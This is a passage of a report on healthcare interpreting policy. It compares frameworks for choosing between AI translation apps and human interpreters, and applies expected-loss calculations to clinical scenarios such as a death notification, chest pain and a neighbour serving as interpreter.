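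The SAFE-AI Task Force, a group of interpreters, academics and language companies, published a decision tree in *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024). If a conversation isn't low-risk, staff use a human interpreter. If it is low-risk and simple, they use AI. If it is low-risk but complicated, they use AI with human oversight if the AI can handle it, and a human interpreter if not. The choice therefore depends mostly on what counts as low-risk. The task force's later toolkit has a five-point scale from "no risk" to "high risk", but Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* points out that it leaves each organisation to define low and high risk for itself. Two hospitals could therefore follow the toolkit and make different decisions about how to interpret a conversation about the same biopsy result.

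Singh and colleagues propose that LingualAI handle routine instructions while certified interpreters supervise and can correct or override it. An interpreter would step in for high-stakes decisions and emotional conversations, when the software has low confidence or detects an ambiguous term, and whenever a user asks. They also suggest using the app in urgent or after-hours care when no interpreter is available.

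In *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) advise hospitals that use machine translation for written text to start with the languages and documents a model has handled well in tests. For example, they consider routine Spanish discharge summaries a good candidate and Korean surgical consent forms a poor one. Translators would still review every draft, and the software would sometimes ask them to justify leaving a sentence unchanged, to counter automation bias. Lopez and colleagues also suggest testing the finished text by having a clinician turn five key points into open questions, which a patient representative answers from the translation alone.

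### What California's hospitals and clinics do

None of the six Californian organisations Haynes studied routinely uses AI to interpret between clinicians and patients. Asian Health Services, which treats more than 50,000 patients in 14 languages, uses it only to draft written translations. The Health Plan of San Joaquin has the same policy. Officials at the state's health and human services agency want accuracy figures for each language and type of text. They gave the example of a model that is 95% accurate on Spanish discharge summaries but below 80% on mental health material in Hmong or Tagalog.

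Children's Hospital Los Angeles treats all discharge papers as critical and has interpreters review every machine draft of a discharge summary before the family gets it. Haynes's case study of the hospital is titled "Defining 'Critical' Versus 'Non-Critical' Translation", but the process it describes doesn't separate the two. The interpreters rated more than 99% of the Spanish drafts "medically acceptable", though Jaide, the software's maker, ran that evaluation. Reviewing every draft is feasible because the drafts are good and most of the hospital's patients who need translation speak one language.

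Contra Costa Health's 11 full-time interpreters have to cover more than a dozen languages, including Khmu, which is spoken in Laos, and Mayan languages. Patients have arrived in labour speaking languages that neither the staff nor LanguageLine could cover. County policy requires a human in the loop for all direct communication with patients, but in an emergency, clinicians have limited discretion to share lab results or treatment instructions without an interpreter.

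Aliados Health, a network of 14 community health centres, is setting up a committee to decide on acceptable uses and liability before it adopts any translation tool. One of its clinicians said, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That rule works for a letter, which the clinician can have checked, but it is harsh on a clinician who has to answer for a conversation when they couldn't understand half of it.

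### Where they agree and conflict

The table shows how the frameworks that cover speech apply to three situations. It includes guidance written for NCIHC, the US interpreters' council, in which Roat (2024) asks hospitals how they will let patients and clinicians accept or decline AI each time they use it.

| | New cancer diagnosis | Suspected heart attack, no interpreter yet | Patient prefers an app for bad news |
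|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM Catalyst* model | Human | Unclear | Preference counts |
| Haynes's tiers | Human | Human | Human |
| SAFE-AI decision tree | Human | Human | Human |
| Singh and colleagues | Human | AI until an interpreter joins | Not covered |
| Contra Costa Health | Human involved | Clinician's discretion | Not covered |
| Roat | Patient and clinician may choose | Not covered | Patient may choose AI |

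The agreement about cancer is weaker evidence than it seems. Roat built on SAFE-AI's guidance, and a vice president of the interpreters' council helped to launch SAFE-AI, so the frameworks are not fully independent. They also rest mainly on expert judgement, the law and what people say they want. Nobody appears to have tested whether patients do better in hospitals that follow one of them.

The frameworks conflict most over emergencies. Haynes's tiers and the SAFE-AI tree both require a human interpreter for a heart attack, but neither covers what to do in the minutes before one is available. The people SAFE-AI consulted may not have seen this as a gap, since only 8% of respondents to a survey for the task force agreed that a machine interpreter is better than none. However, many respondents provide interpreting for a living, and the survey dates from 2023, before the current speech models.

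They also conflict over routine care. Lopez Vera's objection to replacing interpreters with AI in ordinary appointments would rule out much of the hybrid model and part of Haynes's middle tier.

### What should tip the decision

A serious illness makes a mistranslation more harmful, which is a reason to wait for a human interpreter, but it can also make the delay more harmful, which is a reason to start with the app. A hospital that asks only whether a conversation is high-risk can't distinguish between these two risks.

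It helps to ask first what an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. Staff can correct a wrong appointment time by phone the next day, but they can't reverse an operation that a patient agreed to by mistake. Jeffrey Miller of the Health Plan of San Joaquin similarly asks whether an error affects critical information or is "just a missed word here or there".

The chance of an error depends on the language, so a hospital should rely only on tests of speech translated both into and out of the patient's language. A one-way message is safer than a conversation because translators can prepare it in advance. Emotion makes errors more likely. It also makes them harder to notice, because a patient who has just heard the word "cancer" may not be able to repeat an instruction back as a calm patient can.

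Finally, the patient may have a view on whether a human should take over. AUSIT (2025) says that providers who use AI must tell people, so that they can decide whether to accept it or ask for a human.

### A rough calculation

Suppose a doctor has bad news to give. An app is ready now, and an interpreter can come in 25 minutes. The doctor could use the app alone, wait, or start with the app and have the interpreter join later. For each option,

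expected loss = (chance of error × chance it goes unnoticed × harm) + cost of delay + loss from lacking a human

In this example, an unnoticed serious error carries a penalty of 100 points. The error rates below are close to the overall rates that Feinberg and colleagues found for an app that Google has since upgraded. The other numbers are invented.

| | App alone, now | Interpreter in 25 minutes | App now, interpreter joins |
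|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance it goes unnoticed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm from errors | 15 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Loss from lacking a human | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **7.5** | **8** |

With the table's penalty of 0.2 points per minute of delay, waiting for the interpreter scores slightly higher than starting with the app and having the interpreter join. A slightly larger penalty, above 0.22 points a minute, reverses that order. Using the app alone scores higher than waiting only when the penalty is above 0.9 points a minute, and it never scores higher than having an interpreter join. The doctor should therefore call the interpreter straight away, and only then decide whether to start with the app.

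These totals make an early start look better than it is, because the formula counts only errors that nobody notices. When the interpreter joins, they may discover that the patient has believed something false for 25 minutes. The chance of such a late correction is 27% (0.30 × 0.9). If each one adds 20 points, the total for starting early rises from 8 to 13.4, and waiting is better unless each minute of delay adds more than about 0.44 points.

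In this example, waiting is better than using the app alone in both Spanish and Burmese, even though the app's error rates differ widely. Using it alone would lose about 17 points in Spanish, where its error rate is 14%, and about 39 in Burmese, where it is 57%. If a better app matched the interpreter's 5%, starting with it and having the interpreter join would lose 5.5 points, which is better than waiting. Using that app alone would still lose 12.5 points, 10 of them because no human is present. Anyone who values human presence at less than five points would then use the app alone instead of waiting. So as apps improve, the choice depends more on whether human presence matters for its own sake.

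The formula can't settle that question, and it allows enough saved minutes to outweigh a patient's right to an interpreter. It also covers only one patient, although an interpreter helping that patient is unavailable to others. ACP Hospitalist's *Improving interpretation for inpatients* (2024) describes an algorithm that Barwise and colleagues developed to direct scarce interpreters to patients with complex needs, since doctors may otherwise send them to people who need them less. A hospital can also reduce the 25 minutes by paying for a faster service, which changes the answer for every patient.

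### A Somali-speaking family at night

A man has died at two in the morning, and his family, who speak only Somali, are in the waiting room. The doctor should telephone for a Somali interpreter at once and shouldn't announce the death through an app. Feinberg and colleagues didn't test Somali, and machine translation of written Somali has been poor. Suppose the app gets half of all passages wrong, and each minute of waiting adds 0.5 points of harm to the family. Using the app alone would add 35 points, so waiting up to 65 minutes would be better.

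A nurse should sit with the family while they wait, because it is cruel to leave them alone to guess. In case they ask whether he is dead, or the interpreter is hours away, the hospital needs a sentence that a qualified interpreter has recorded in advance: "I am very sorry. He has died. We are finding an interpreter so that we can talk with you." The recording avoids nearly all the risk of a mistranslation. Roat advises hospitals to check which regional dialects their patients speak. This matters for the recording because some Somali families speak Maay, which differs considerably from standard Somali.

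The family will have questions that a recording can't answer, such as what happened and whether he suffered. If they are Muslim, as most Somalis are, they may also ask how soon they can bury him. They will still need the interpreter for these questions, even if they already know that he is dead.

### Chest pain and a 12-minute wait

A patient arrives with crushing chest pain, and the interpreting service quotes a wait of 12 minutes. The doctor should start with the app while waiting for the interpreter. If each minute of delay adds a penalty of 5 points, waiting to start has a total penalty of 62.5 points, compared with 13.4 for starting with the app, including late corrections. Waiting would be the better choice only if the penalty for delay were less than about 0.9 points a minute.

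Staff can do much of the early work with few words, including recording the heart's electrical activity, taking blood and looking at the patient's medicine boxes. The doctor should use the app for short questions and requests with answers that are easy to check, such as "Did it start today?" or "Show me where it hurts." The patient can hold up fingers to show how many hours ago it started.

Once the interpreter joins, the doctor should ask again about allergies, blood thinners and when the pain began, because a wrong answer to any of these could change the treatment. If the patient needs a procedure to open a blocked artery, the interpreter should interpret the consent discussion unless even that delay would be dangerous. This plan departs from Haynes's tiers but fits the emergency exception described by US regulators, which requires a qualified person to check the machine's translation afterwards.

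### A patient whose interpreter is a neighbour

Suppose a woman waiting for a biopsy result asks for an interpreting app because the clinic's only interpreter for her language lives on her street. The clinic should first offer her a telephone or video interpreter from another city, who doesn't need to know her name, because she may think the app is the only way to keep her result private.

If she still wants the app, the doctor should respect that. She loses little by not having a human interpreter, and may even gain, because she wants to avoid the neighbour's presence. At the Spanish error rate, the expected harm from errors is about 7 points for the app and 2.5 for an interpreter, so the app is better than the neighbour if she counts the loss of privacy as more than about 5 points of harm. An interpreter she doesn't know is probably better than both. The doctor should tell her who can read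 the app's transcripts, speak in short sentences, and ask her to explain the result in her own words.

The clinic should choose between the app and a human interpreter when it takes the biopsy. If it lets patients use the app for good results but requires a human interpreter for bad ones, a patient who sees an interpreter will know that she has cancer before anyone speaks.

### A relative who wants the diagnosis withheld

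Suppose a son asks the doctor not to tell his mother that she has cancer. The conversation is rarely urgent, so the doctor should wait for a qualified interpreter and not let the son interpret. The doctor can ask the son what he fears and explain that his mother will decide how much she hears. With the son out of the room, the doctor then asks her, through the interpreter, whether she wants to know the details herself or would rather the doctor spoke to her son.

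If she chooses not to know, the doctor can respect that and ask again later. If she wants to know, her son's objection doesn't override her wish. The interpreter should know about the son's request beforehand, in case he repeats it to them.

An app could reveal the diagnosis by accident. If the son made his request in English at the bedside while the app was listening, it would translate it aloud for his mother. A strict human interpreter would also translate the request, but would normally have warned everyone first.

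### Signals to stop using the app

Some serious conversations begin as routine ones. Parents told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues that they would use AI for quick exchanges with nurses, and a frightening question can easily come up in one. Staff need to know in advance what should make them stop using the AI.

| Signal | Example | Why to switch |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected grave finding | A sonographer using an app at a routine pregnancy scan can't find a heartbeat | Nobody booked an interpreter for this news |
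| Distress | The patient cries, goes silent or talks over the app | Speech is harder to recognise, and the patient may miss what the app says |
| Contradictory answers | She says she takes no medicines, then names one | One of the answers may be a mistranslation |
| Repeated requests | She asks the same question three times | She may not have received an answer, or may be unable to accept it |
| A decision about limiting treatment | The doctor raises resuscitation or stopping dialysis | A misunderstanding could be irreversible |

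If a patient gives contradictory answers, the clinician can rephrase the question once, then switch to a human interpreter if the answer still makes no sense. The clinician should always call an interpreter for an unexpected grave finding or a decision about limiting treatment. *Beyond translation* recommends a professional interpreter whenever staff are unsure that a patient has understood, whatever AI tools they have.

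A low threshold will produce false alarms, but these cost little. Singh and colleagues put the price of ten minutes with a telephone or video interpreter at $6.90 to $10.60, compared with three or four cents for LingualAI. The bigger danger is that an app raises so many alarms that clinicians start to ignore them. If distress sets off an alarm in most of a cancer clinic's appointments, the clinic should book interpreters for them in advance.

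### Who may call for a human

The patient, the clinician and any interpreter who is monitoring should each be able to stop the app without the others' agreement. Patients need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its translation, such as a large button labelled "I want a person" in their own language. They shouldn't have to give a reason. Brandenberger and colleagues advise patients to ask for another form of interpreting if they are uncomfortable with the app, and warn that doctors risk malpractice claims if they rely too heavily on poorly tested translations.

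The clinician also has to understand the patient, so they may call a human interpreter even when the patient prefers the AI app. The clinician should explain why and let the patient refuse a particular interpreter, such as a neighbour. But a clinician shouldn't be able to refuse a patient's request for a human interpreter because the clinic is running late.

Relatives and nurses can raise a concern too, and the clinician should then pause and check. Software can add alerts when its confidence score is low, but it shouldn't be able to cancel a call made by a person.

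A human can take over only if an interpreter is available. The SAFE-AI toolkit includes model contract terms that require human backup, according to MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"*. A hospital should also test that backup overnight and in the less common languages its patients speak.

When someone calls for a human interpreter, the clinician should stop giving new information, tell the patient that an interpreter is coming, and stay in the room. The sonographer, for example, could use the app for one sentence: "I need a doctor to look at this with me, and I am calling an interpreter." The interpreter needs a short briefing on what the app has told the patient before speaking to her. The clinician then asks the patient to explain what she has understood so far and corrects any mistakes before going on.
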